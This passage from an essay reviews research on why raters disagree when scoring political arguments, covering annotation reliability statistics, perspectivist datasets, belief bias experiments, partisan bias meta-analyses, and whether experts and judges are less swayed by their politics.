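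Politics does not clearly explain the rest of the gap. The pupils wrote about how to spend school funding, what to do about a badly behaved classmate and who was to blame for a bicycle accident, and few raters will have had strong views on these. But the question-and-answer posts came from a category called "Law & Ethics". Many of those users only wanted legal advice, but others asked questions such as whether courts should try juveniles as adults, which is as contested as the topics in a debate forum.

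Raters can also disagree for reasons other than their politics. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccines. The raters' party affected how they classified a comment's subject, but had no detectable effect on whether they thought the writer had been vaccinated. Yet they agreed more on the subject (a kappa of 0.51) than on vaccination (0.43), presumably because many comments didn't make clear whether the writer had been vaccinated. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) analysed scores for 6,323 written answers about COVID-19 from Ecuador and Peru, and found that how difficult the question was accounted for much more of the variation than who the rater was.

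Alpha also depends on how much the texts really differ. Suppose two raters' scores for the same essay have an average squared difference of 0.2. If the essays range from hopeless to excellent, so that D_e is 4, alpha is 0.95. If the essays are all middling and D_e is only 0.4, the same squared difference gives an alpha of 0.5. A set of essays by children of about ten and about fifteen probably contains large differences in skill.

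The two kinds of study differ in training, rubric, type of text and topic, so nobody can say how much of the gap each difference explains. A researcher could learn more by having the essay specialists score political arguments with the same rubric, or score pupils' essays on abortion as well as on bicycle accidents.

### Who are the raters?

Researchers could check whether political views explain some of the disagreement if they knew the raters' views, but they seldom do. Of the 103 datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed, 45 give no information about the raters. The most commonly reported characteristics are education (25 datasets) and age (18). Only five datasets record the raters' stance on the issues, and only three record their political views. For nearly all the others, nobody can now find out whether raters gave higher scores to their own side. Instructing raters to ignore their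 personal opinions, as IBM did, is sensible but doesn't show that they succeeded.

Researchers chose raters for 22 of the datasets because they were students or otherwise easy to recruit. Raters who worked in-house, rather than through a crowd platform, had a higher education in every case where the researchers reported it, and often a background in language technology. For three datasets, the researchers dropped people whose ratings were inconsistent with the others'. This automatically raises alpha, whether those people were careless or had a different point of view. Romberg and colleagues criticise the practice for treating diversity as error.

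### Should researchers average the ratings?

Most researchers combine the ratings of an argument into an average or a majority vote and publish only the result, which loses information. An average of 3 on a five-point scale can mean that every rater found the argument mediocre, or that half gave it 1 and half gave it 5. If seven raters are liberals and three are conservatives, a majority vote can also completely hide what the conservatives thought.

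Romberg and colleagues want researchers to keep and publish each person's ratings, along with relevant facts about that person. This is part of a movement in language technology called perspectivism, whose supporters hold that some tasks have more than one correct answer. Only 24 of the 103 datasets include individual ratings. Developers can use such ratings to train a model to predict the spread of opinion about an argument, or how a particular kind of reader would rate it.

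It is hard to predict which arguments will divide raters. Homayounirad and colleagues compared two approaches. The more natural one is to predict which values each of four raters would see behind an argument, then check whether the predictions differ. Even the best version did worse than random guessing, with an F1 score of 0.36. The successful model ignored who the raters were and directly predicted whether they would disagree. Researchers could use a model of this kind to identify arguments that need more raters, but not to find out what any rater thinks.

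Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested several methods of predicting individual ratings across many datasets in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026). The methods generally worked best for people who tend to agree with others and worst for people with unusual views. This is a problem for perspectivism because averaging also obscures those unusual views.

A more basic objection is that some disagreement is error. Lauscher and colleagues noticed that their raters disagreed especially about sarcastic or ironic texts, such as the forum post about "Our Leader's beliefs". A rater who takes satire literally has misread it, and it would be strange to preserve the misreading as a perspective. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes between disagreement that comes from who the raters are and disagreement that researchers can remove by improving the task, for instance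 by leaving out ambiguous texts. Many political judgments involve both kinds of disagreement.

Romberg and colleagues accept that their figures don't separate error from legitimate difference. But they also argue that judgments of argument quality are substantially subjective, because even the Dagstuhl experts, who had devised the scheme, agreed only modestly. This doesn't quite follow, since experts can also misread a text or apply their own scheme carelessly, and alpha has the same value whatever caused the disagreement.

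Researchers can learn more about why raters disagree by looking for patterns in their answers. A careless rater will give different answers when asked again a month later, whereas one who thinks that a state may never kill a prisoner will keep rejecting arguments that assume it may. *ARGUS* (2026) analysed labels from seven trained raters who disagreed about which online comments counted as stories, and concluded that the raters had stable differences in perspective. Consistent answers can still be wrong, for example when a rater has misunderstood the instructions. Even so, there is a strong practical case for keeping individual ratings, because researchers can average them later but can't recover them from an average.

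### What low reliability costs

For many purposes researchers do need one score for each argument, and they can make it more reliable by averaging over more raters. The Spearman-Brown formula, from the theory of mental testing, predicts how much this helps. Suppose that every rating is the sum of something all raters respond to and a random error of the rater's own. If r is the reliability of a single rating, the shared part makes up a fraction r of the variance (the usual measure of how much scores vary) and the error makes up 1 − r. Averaging over k raters leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the errors by k. The reliability of the average is then

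r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

We can reasonably treat alpha as the reliability of a single rating when scores are on a numerical scale. On that assumption, the average rating from ten Dagstuhl crowd workers has a reliability of 1.4 / 2.26, or about 0.62.

| Reliability of one rating | 3 raters | 10 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (Dagstuhl crowd workers) | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
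| 0.23 (Dagstuhl students) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.44 (Dagstuhl experts) | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

So it takes about 25 crowd workers to reach the usual standard of 0.8, and three experts are more reliable than ten crowd workers.

The IBM data allow a rough test of the formula. Gretz and colleagues split the ten ratings of each argument into two sets of five and calculated a quality score from each set. With a single-rater reliability of 0.12, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 between the two scores. The actual correlation was 0.42.

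Averaging ratings from more crowd workers gives researchers a better estimate of how the typical crowd worker would respond, but agreement between individual workers stays at 0.14 however many there are. Hayes and Krippendorff therefore warn against confusing the reliability of an average with agreement between raters.

If one crowd worker scores one argument a point higher than another, the best estimate is that the two would differ by only 0.14 points if a very large number of crowd workers scored them. If the one-point difference is between averages of ten workers' scores, the best estimate is 0.62 points. A researcher who uses a handful of ratings to pick "strong" and "weak" arguments for an experiment on persuasion may therefore get two sets of nearly equal quality. If the two sets then turn out to be equally persuasive, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the audience doesn't respond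 to reasons.

Rating errors also shrink correlations. If the true correlation between an argument's quality and how far it changes attitudes is 0.5, a study that measures quality with one crowd worker per argument should find a correlation of about 0.19, and one with ten should find about 0.39. Statistical corrections can make up for this if the errors are random.

Large differences in average scores can still be trustworthy. IBM showed new raters pairs of arguments for the same side of the same topic and asked which was better. When the original scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) differed by more than 0.75, the new raters chose the higher-scoring argument every time, excluding the few pairs on which they were divided. When the scores differed by 0.25 or less, they chose it only 66% of the time. But fewer than 1% of the pairs had a gap of more than 0.75, and the arguments at the extremes were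 easy to judge, with one of the worst reading "i think the same as you, they should ban".

### Why a like-minded panel can agree and still be wrong

The Spearman-Brown formula counts everything raters have in common as signal, including their politics. Suppose half the arguments in a study favour the death penalty and half oppose it. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that argument quality accounts for 10% of the variance in each person's ratings, the agreement effect for 50%, and random error for 40%. One researcher recruits ten supporters of the death penalty. Another recruits five supporters and five opponents, who lean equally strongly towards their own side.

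| | Ten supporters | Five supporters, five opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Share of the variance in average scores due to quality | 16% | 71% |

The ten supporters agree with one another well because they share a sense of quality and a political view. Their average has a reliability of 0.94 by the Spearman-Brown formula, which is high enough for almost any journal, but the average mostly measures which side an argument is on. In the mixed panel the two political leanings cancel out, so the average is a much better measure of quality even though the raters hardly agree. Real supporters and opponents may not lean equally strongly, in which case some of the political effect would remain.

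So a high alpha doesn't establish that the ratings measure argument strength. Krippendorff notes in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti* that researchers rarely have a trusted standard for testing the accuracy of coding, so they rely on whether different people reproduce the same results. No such standard exists for the quality of arguments about the death penalty.

The Dagstuhl experts' scores are an imperfect standard for judging the other groups' accuracy. Of the two untrained groups, the students agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did (0.23 against 0.14). But the students' average scores for overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 3, differed from the experts' by 0.69 points on average, compared with 0.43 for the crowd workers. Romberg and colleagues found that expert and crowd scores followed the same general trend, while the students' scores were close to random with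 respect to both. If the experts are roughly right about quality, the students were less accurate than the crowd workers despite agreeing more with one another.

Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,013 Americans for *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, with nearly equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and of men and women. Each person read about ten sentences on human cloning or the minimum wage and decided which of them contained a claim or an argument, a simpler task than scoring quality. Agreement was highest between groups that shared a gender or a political alignment. Conservative men agreed least with everyone else, including conservative women, and tended to count more sentences as arguments.

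The sentences came from an existing dataset, so Jakobsen and colleagues could compare the new labels with the originals. They tested four sets of instructions on different participants, and the liberals' labels matched the originals best under three of them. The researchers inferred that the original raters were probably liberal, and mostly women. Two expert raters of the original dataset had a reported kappa of 0.72, which is good for such a task but could not show that raters with other politics would have labelled the sentences differently.

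## How much does agreeing with the conclusion raise the rating?

The more that agreeing with a conclusion raises a rater's score, the less we can trust the scores of a like-minded panel. This effect can be measured most cleanly in formal logic, because whether an argument is logically valid doesn't depend on the rater's politics.

### Political syllogisms

People tend to accept an argument as valid when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If everything made of plants is healthy, and cigarettes are made of plants, it follows that cigarettes are healthy, but many people deny that it follows. Far fewer deny it when the argument is about salads. Almost everyone has the same beliefs about cigarettes and salads, so belief bias leads people to make the same mistakes. On political topics, it should lead liberals and conservatives to make opposite ones.

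Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, tested this in three studies. One of their arguments went roughly like this:

> Judge Wilson believes that if a living thing isn't a person, people have the right to end its life. She also believes that a fetus is a person. So she concludes that nobody has the right to end the life of a fetus.

The argument is invalid. Its first premise is only about living things that are not persons, so nothing follows from it about persons. The same reasoning would prove that Berlin is in France, since cities outside Europe aren't in France, and Berlin is in Europe. But someone who already opposes abortion may not notice the error.

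In the first study, 924 visitors to a psychology website each judged 16 short, formal arguments, half of them valid. Half of the arguments had conclusions that liberals tend to believe, such as "Abortion is not murder", and the other half had conclusions that conservatives tend to believe, such as "Tax increases harm the economy". Participants were told to assume that the premises were true and to decide only whether the conclusion followed. The second study used more conversational arguments, like the one about Judge Wilson, and began with a short training session in which participants got feedback on their answers. The third used the same arguments as the second, with a nationally representative sample of Americans that left out moderates.

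| Study | Participants | Political arguments per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors, formal arguments | 924 | 16 | 73% |
| Website visitors, conversational arguments | 1,489 | 4 | 53% |
| National sample, conversational arguments | 1,109 | 4 | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most people could hardly do the task once the arguments sounded like ordinary speech, even after training.

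In the first study, the more conservative participants were, the more often they accepted arguments with conservative conclusions and the less often they accepted arguments with liberal ones, whether or not the arguments were valid. Liberals therefore caught more of the invalid arguments for conservative conclusions than conservatives did, but they also wrongly rejected more of the valid ones. The reverse was true for arguments with liberal conclusions. Ratings in the second study followed the same pattern. Only half of it replicated in the national sample, where conservatism raised ratings of arguments with conservative conclusions but made no detectable difference to ratings of arguments with liberal ones.

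Gampa and colleagues describe these effects as modest. Liberals and conservatives in the national sample did equally well on non-political arguments, so a difference in logical skill can't explain the results.

### Everyday arguments

Everyday political arguments have no established correct rating, so researchers create a difference in quality themselves and compare its effect on ratings with the effect of agreement. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) made this comparison in three experiments on topics such as abortion, gun control and climate change, reported in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. Hedrih (2025) describes how the experiments worked in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

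Participants recruited through the online platform Prolific first rated eight political claims from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then rated the quality of one argument about each claim, which was either good or bad. The good arguments offered statistics or a causal explanation, for instance that the US gun homicide rate is 25 times the average of comparable rich countries. The bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first two experiments, 49 other people, mostly Democrats, had compared the good and bad arguments side by side and judged the good ones better.

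In the first experiment, participants gave the good arguments higher ratings than the bad ones. But the difference in ratings between arguments they agreed with and those they disagreed with was roughly three times as large.

Stating their beliefs first might have led participants to think those beliefs were relevant to the ratings, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments first. The results were the same, and the order made no apparent difference.

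The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and used two kinds of bad argument. Some appealed to an authority figure, and others were inconsistent, mixing evidence for and against the conclusion. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, followed by opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants still gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics.

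This rules out the possibility that each side read a stronger passage for its own view. It is weaker evidence that people ignored the argument, because someone who cares more about a woman's bodily autonomy than about the life of a fetus can reasonably think that a passage mentioning both supports legal abortion better than it supports a ban.

The agreement effect also appears outside American politics. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 840 British adults, in which people favourable to immigrants and people opposed to them both gave higher ratings to arguments on their own side.

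### How bad were the bad arguments?

The finding that belief matters three times as much as quality depends on the particular gap in quality used for the comparison. A wider gap would have given a smaller ratio, so the figure is not a general fact about people.

In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) had 152 Americans rate 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. The good argument for legal abortion was that Roe v. Wade balanced a woman's right to bodily autonomy against an unborn child's right to life by allowing abortion only before the child could survive outside the womb. The inconsistent argument combined the claims that abortion protects women's health, that it treats human lives as disposable, and that it protects bodily autonomy. The appeal to authority relied mainly on President Biden's support for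 abortion rights.

Each step toward agreement on the seven-point belief scale raised an argument's rating by about 0.325 points, so the six steps from one end of the scale to the other raised it by about 1.95 points. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 112 participants in which the effect was smaller, at 0.20 points per step.

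| Good arguments compared with | Participants | Full agreement effect | Difference in quality ratings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to authority | 152 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| Inconsistent arguments | 152 | 1.95 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Inconsistent arguments | 112 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 1.8 |

The first two rows come from the same people, and the ratio nearly doubles only because the bad arguments are of a different kind. The ratio would probably have fallen below 1 if the bad arguments had been gibberish, and it might have been very large if their only flaw had been a subtle statistical error.

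The ratio also depends on which people you compare. The full agreement effect is the difference between someone who thinks a claim is extremely false and someone who thinks it is extremely true. In the 2024 experiment, the ratings of two people who lean slightly in opposite directions, at 3 and 5 on the belief scale, would differ by about 0.65 points. That is less than the difference between the ratings of a good argument and an inconsistent one.

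Some of the agreement effect may also come from disputed premises. The good argument for legal abortion assumes that an unborn child has only the potential for life until it can survive outside the womb, which many opponents of abortion deny. They could give the argument a low score for that reason, as careful raters with different values sometimes should. This couldn't happen in the syllogism studies if participants followed the instruction to take the premises as true.

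So researchers can't use the figure of three from these experiments to correct ratings in another study. But the experiments do show that, for people with firm views, agreeing or disagreeing with an argument's conclusion can affect its rating more than whether the argument is reasonable or plainly defective.

### Worse judgment or a lower bar?

People might overrate arguments for their own side because liking a conclusion makes it harder for them to tell good arguments from bad ones. Or they might tell them apart just as well, but accept weaker arguments for conclusions they like, as an examiner might set a lower pass mark for a favourite pupil.

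Psychologists can separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which they also use to study how well people detect faint lights and sounds. The theory assumes that each argument gives the reader an impression of strength, and that the reader accepts the argument if the impression is above some bar. The hit rate H is the share of good arguments the reader accepts. The false alarm rate F is the share of bad arguments the reader accepts. Two quantities follow from these:

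d′ = z(H) − z(F)

C = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the reader tells good arguments from bad, and is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. C measures how strict the reader is, and is negative for a lenient reader and positive for a strict one.

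The table shows two imaginary readers. Reader A uses a lower bar for congenial arguments, and Reader B is worse at telling them apart.

| | Good arguments accepted | Bad arguments accepted | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, congenial conclusions | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Reader A, uncongenial conclusions | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Reader B, congenial conclusions | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
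| Reader B, uncongenial conclusions | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

Reader A's scores still contain useful information about which arguments on the same side are better, and a researcher could recover it by comparing only arguments for the same conclusion. When Reader B agrees with the conclusion, the scores contain much less of that information, and no adjustment can restore it.

Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, found that students behave like Reader A. In three experiments, 40, 118 and 173 students read one-sentence arguments about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children and whether television violence causes real violence. They decided whether the reason in each argument supported the claim. A typical bad argument was that television violence does not cause real violence because violent programmes contain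 mostly males.

In all three experiments, students set a lower bar for arguments whose claims they believed. Belief had no detectable effect in any of them on d′, the students' ability to tell good arguments from bad. The second experiment included students with neutral views, who were no better at this than students with strong views. In the third, students who did well on questions from the American law school admission test had a higher d′, but they shifted the bar about as much as everyone else. This conflicts with a 1997 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who found that people whose ratings of arguments were closer to those of experts were also less influenced by their beliefs.

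These experiments used only two topics, and they tested an unusually obvious flaw, a reason completely irrelevant to the claim. But all three syllogism studies found a similar pattern. Whether the conclusion matched a participant's politics affected ratings by about the same amount for valid and invalid arguments, as we would expect if agreement changed the bar.

A higher bar for the other side's arguments also explains why liberals and conservatives each caught more of the invalid ones. A reader who rejects more arguments of every kind will reject more bad ones, so the result doesn't by itself show that people are better at identifying bad reasoning in others than in themselves, as Gampa and colleagues suggest. Similarly, Kelly cites evidence that people are better at detecting a fallacy when they disbelieve its conclusion, but this shows better judgment only if they don't also reject more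 of the good arguments for that conclusion.

For everyday arguments, the result depended on the method of analysis. In a 2023 conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann analysed one set of ratings in two ways. Using a linear model, which treats each step on the rating scale as equal, they found no evidence that the gap in ratings between good and bad arguments depended on belief. They then reduced each rating to "good" or "bad" and applied signal detection theory, and found that participants were better at telling good arguments from bad when their beliefs were stronger.

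The two analyses can give different results because a constant gap on one scale needn't be constant on the other. If people accept 50% of bad arguments and 70% of good ones, d′ is 0.52. If they accept 75% and 95%, the gap is still 20 percentage points but d′ is 0.97. Neither analysis is obviously right. Reducing a six-point rating to two categories loses information, while the linear model assumes that the difference between 1 and 2 means the same as the difference between 5 and 6. The later experiments with 152 and 112 participants also found no such dependence, but they used linear models too, so they don't show which analysis is right. It is therefore fairly well established that people apply a lower standard to arguments whose conclusions they agree with, but still uncertain whether their beliefs also affect how well they tell good everyday arguments from bad.

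### Looking harder for faults

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed an explanation for why people apply a different standard to arguments they disagree with. In their account, reading any argument automatically brings some of the reader's existing beliefs to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, the reader more or less takes it at face value. If it conflicts with them, the reader deliberately searches their memory for material that would undermine it, and whatever they find lowers the rating.

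They tested this on 54 students at the University of Michigan, who had given their opinions on a range of issues four to six weeks earlier. The students read one argument for and one against each of seven positions. For example, the argument for abolishing the death penalty was that keeping it risks sentencing innocent people to death, and the argument against was that an executed person can never commit another crime. The instructions stressed that students should rate how well the conclusion followed from the premise and ignore whether they agreed with it.

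On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments about half as strong when they disagreed with the conclusion as when they agreed with it, and they spent longer reading the arguments when they disagreed. Afterwards they had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind about each of seven conclusions. When they disagreed with a conclusion, they wrote mostly objections to it, sometimes more than three for every point in its favour.

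Students wrote clearly more about conclusions they disagreed with than about ones they agreed with on three issues, including the death penalty and abortion, and the difference was close to significant on a fourth. If people simply knew more arguments for their own side, and these came to mind whatever they were reading, students should have written about as much in response to both kinds of conclusion.

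The two exceptions to the main pattern were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these issues. In a second experiment, with 85 students at Brown University, they examined emotion separately by choosing people with similar knowledge of the death penalty. Supporters of the death penalty with strong feelings about it rated an argument against it lower than other supporters did, but the overall test of whether emotion increased the agreement effect fell just short of statistical significance.

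The evidence for the memory search is indirect. Students wrote down their thoughts after finishing the ratings and saw only the conclusions while they wrote. The task therefore shows that people can readily produce objections to views they reject, but not that these objections caused the low ratings. Longer reading times could also have other causes, such as surprise. Wolfe and Kurby cite two later experiments with longer texts in which people's beliefs rarely predicted how long they spent reading.

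Wolfe and Kurby found that people judged uncongenial arguments no more accurately than congenial ones, though one might expect greater accuracy if people examine uncongenial arguments more closely. Edwards and Smith couldn't test for a difference in accuracy because they had deliberately made all their arguments moderately strong and open to objection. The two studies' results are compatible if people who look for faults find something to object to in good arguments as well as bad ones. Wolfe and Kurby themselves interpret closer scrutiny as a higher standard.

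Another possibility is that readers mentally add support to the arguments they like. An argument for gun control might remind a supporter of other facts in its favour, and the supporter might credit the argument with them. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues reasoned that such readers should later be more likely to think they had read statements that fit their beliefs, including ones that weren't in the argument. They gave their 112 participants a surprise memory test with ten statements for each argument. Beliefs didn't consistently affect memory, so the results don't support this explanation.

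### The average over 51 experiments

The most comprehensive estimate comes from *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which combined 51 American experiments with a total of 18,815 participants. In each experiment, people evaluated information that either favoured or challenged their political side but was otherwise as nearly identical as possible. For example, in Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 experiment on capital punishment, participants rated the methods of a study that had found either that executions deter murder or that they increase it.

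The average effect was a correlation of 0.245 (95% confidence interval 0.208 to 0.280), which is roughly equivalent to people rating congenial information half a standard deviation higher than uncongenial information. A randomly chosen rating of congenial information would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of uncongenial information about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

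Correlations varied widely between experiments, from almost zero to 0.70, and Ditto and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie between about 0 and 0.49. Two of the best-known experiments had some of the largest effects and some of the smallest samples. The capital punishment experiment had a correlation of 0.64 among 48 participants, and a 2003 experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, in which people judged a welfare policy according to which party supposedly backed it, had one of 0.70 among 79. The average was 0.27 in published experiments and 0.14 in the nine unpublished ones. Other checks for publication bias found no evidence of it, but this gap suggests that the published literature may overstate the effect.

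The estimate is also based mostly on judgments of scientific studies, policies or the conduct of politicians, rather than of arguments. Ditto and colleagues left out experiments that used persuasive essays for opposite sides, because such essays differ in more than their conclusions. This makes the comparison fairer but removes the disagreements about premises and values that arise when people rate real arguments. The agreement effect in ordinary ratings of political arguments may therefore be larger than 0.245, and a smaller share of it may be bias. Edwards and Smith used arguments that differed in content, and found correlations of about 0.7 between students' views on the death penalty and their ratings.

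### Are liberals and conservatives equally affected?

Ditto and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference well within chance. Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that the two sides are equally biased. They argued that researchers had chosen issues and materials in ways that tended to hide differences between liberals and conservatives. They also denied that the effect is irrational, and held that other research shows that habits of careful thinking are more common among American liberals.

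In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues pointed out that the experiments covered many of the most divisive issues in American politics, including abortion, gun control, immigration and global warming. They accepted that researchers had probably looked for issues on which the two sides have opposite preferences of similar strength. But they argued that a fair comparison requires this, and that equal preferences need not lead to equal bias. For instance, Democrats might judge a policy by its contents while Republicans judge it by which party proposed it. Most of the researchers had not been trying to compare the two sides, so they are less likely to have arranged the outcome.

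The reply is convincing about the average over these experiments, but the average might differ for other political issues, since nobody has defined a representative sample of them. The way researchers classify people may matter too. In the five experiments that sorted participants by their position on the issue itself, the correlation was 0.42 for conservatives and 0.17 for liberals, whereas in the 19 that used general ideology it was slightly higher for liberals. With so few experiments in the first group, this could be chance. The syllogism studies can't settle the question, because whether a conclusion was liberal or conservative affected conservatives' agreement with it more than liberals'. In the national sample, average agreement with the two kinds of conclusion differed by 1.48 points among conservatives and 0.39 among liberals.

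Even if the two sides are equally biased on average, their biases may differ on the topic a researcher chooses. One experiment on health care in the collection had a correlation of 0.11 for Democrats and 0.45 for Republicans. In another, on gun control, both liberals (a correlation of 0.27) and conservatives (0.25) favoured the results that suited liberals. A panel of raters with equal numbers from those two groups would therefore have given the liberal results higher scores on average, even though the experiment's combined estimate of 0.01 looks like an absence of bias.

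## Are experts less swayed by their politics?

Researchers who distrust ordinary raters often turn to experts, assuming that training teaches people to judge an argument on its merits, whatever they think of its conclusion. Some psychologists even use experts' ratings as the correct answers in a test.

### Experts as the answer key

Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the Argument Evaluation Test in 1997 to measure how well people judge arguments independently of what they already believe. Muenchow, Richter and colleagues describe it as well established. Test-takers say how far they agree with a series of opinions, many of them political. They also read 23 short exchanges in which someone called Dale gives a reason for one of these opinions, a critic objects, and Dale replies. They rate each reply from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong), taking the stated facts as true.

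The last item, reproduced in the Philosophy Forum thread *How to test rationality?*, is about a fuel-efficient jet engine. Dale thinks the government should keep developing it because it could save $1.5 billion over ten years. The critic objects that finishing it will cost more than $2 billion. Dale replies that the government has already invested $4 billion and would be foolish to waste the money. His reply commits the sunk cost fallacy, because the $4 billion is gone whatever the government does next.

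The eight experts who rated the replies were Stanovich, West, and six philosophy professors at the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley. The 1997 paper, quoted in *How to test rationality?*, calls the median of their ratings the "objective index of argument quality".

The experts' median rating for the jet engine reply was 1.5. With eight raters, this means exactly four rated the reply very weak and four rated it higher, even though it is a textbook fallacy. Some items have a median of 2.5, which means the experts split four to four over whether the reply was weak or strong. A contributor to the thread also noticed two items in which Dale says, in effect, that people will disobey the law anyway. The experts' median was 1 for one reply and 2 for the other. There may be a good reason for the difference, but it could also reflect what the experts thought of the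 two laws. In another item, Dale defends the death penalty by saying that murderers get what they deserve. Retributivists accept that premise but many other people don't, so the experts could hardly rate the reply without drawing on their own views about punishment.

Stanovich and West scored each participant with a regression, a statistical method that here jointly estimates how closely the participant's ratings follow the experts' ratings and the participant's own opinions. A large weight on the experts' ratings counts as good judgment, and a large weight on the participant's opinions as belief bias.

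This corrects for the participants' politics but not for the experts'. Suppose that all eight experts lean left, and rate left-wing replies half a point too high and right-wing replies half a point too low. Suppose also that a left-wing and a right-wing participant are equally good judges and equally biased. Each gives a reply 0.5 points for every point of true quality, adds 0.3 if it is on their own side and subtracts 0.3 if it is on the other. Let Q be a reply's true quality, and let S be 1 for a left-wing reply and −1 for a right-wing one. The experts' rating is then E = Q + 0.5S. Substituting E − 0.5S for Q gives:

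Left-wing participant: 0.5Q + 0.3S = 0.5E + 0.05S

Right-wing participant: 0.5Q − 0.3S = 0.5E − 0.55S

Both participants get the same weight on the experts' ratings (0.5). Their true belief bias is also the same, but the left-wing participant appears to have almost none (0.05) and the right-wing participant a lot (0.55).

The calculation assumes that the participants' stated opinions capture their politics perfectly. If the regression left out their opinions, the right-wing participant would also look like a worse judge, with a weight of 0.28 on the experts' ratings compared with 0.52 for the left-wing participant, assuming that true quality has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to side. The real test would fall between these two cases, because a single answer about each issue measures someone's views only roughly.

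### Bias in a scale of open-mindedness

Stanovich later found roughly this kind of bias in another of his instruments. In the 1990s he and his colleagues wrote a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and taking it seriously. Several items were about whether people should revise their beliefs in response to evidence, and religious people scored badly on them.

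Stanovich and Maggie Toplak reexamined these items in *The Need for Intellectual Diversity in Psychological Science* (2019). They concluded that secular participants took "beliefs" to mean ordinary opinions about the world, which evidence can easily change, while religious participants thought of their faith. In Quillette's *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (2021), Stanovich writes that people have no general tendency to revise their beliefs, because their willingness to do so depends on the belief. He adds that psychology's errors of this type always favour the same side.

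The word "always" goes well beyond what one questionnaire can establish, but the case illustrates how experts can miss a political lean they share. The researchers specialized in biased thinking, yet they took about two decades to see the problem. They corrected it themselves, and Stanovich told The College Fix that he wanted to publish quickly to remedy a possible error in research he had helped create. A more recent 13-item questionnaire, described in PsyPost's *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology*, avoids the word "belief."

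### Judges and the law

The best evidence that training protects people from political bias comes from law. In *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* (2015), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each problem depended on an ambiguous statute, and participants had to decide, as if they were the judge, whether the defendants had broken it.

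The first statute banned "depositing" junk or other debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a stretch of desert on the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who would drink the water themselves while building a border fence.

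In the second problem, a police officer leaked confidential information about a private citizen. The law made it a crime to "knowingly violate" a ban on such leaks, and the officer claimed not to have known about the ban. The question was whether "knowingly" meant that he had to know about the ban or only that he had to know what he was doing. In one version, he warned a family-planning centre offering abortion services that a job applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group. In the other, he warned a religious centre counselling women against abortion that a job applicant belonged to a pro-choice group.

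The statutes meant the same thing regardless of who the defendants were or whom the officer had warned, so participants who let these details affect their decision were using something the law treats as irrelevant. Kahan and colleagues measured political outlook afterwards with four questions, such as whether society would be better off if wealth were more equally distributed. They used the answers to place participants on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian.

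In the desert case, 77% of hierarchical individualists among the public found a violation when the defendants were aid workers, but 41% did when they were building the fence. Egalitarian communitarians showed the opposite pattern, with 52% finding a violation by the aid workers and 74% by the fence builders. The officer's case divided the public less. When he had helped the anti-abortion centre, 60% of egalitarian individualists thought he had broken the law, compared with 39% of hierarchical communitarians. When he had helped the other centre, the two groups hardly differed.

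The table shows the researchers' estimates of how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their outlook than when it went against it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Desert case | Officer's case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 | 16 | 22 (±6) |
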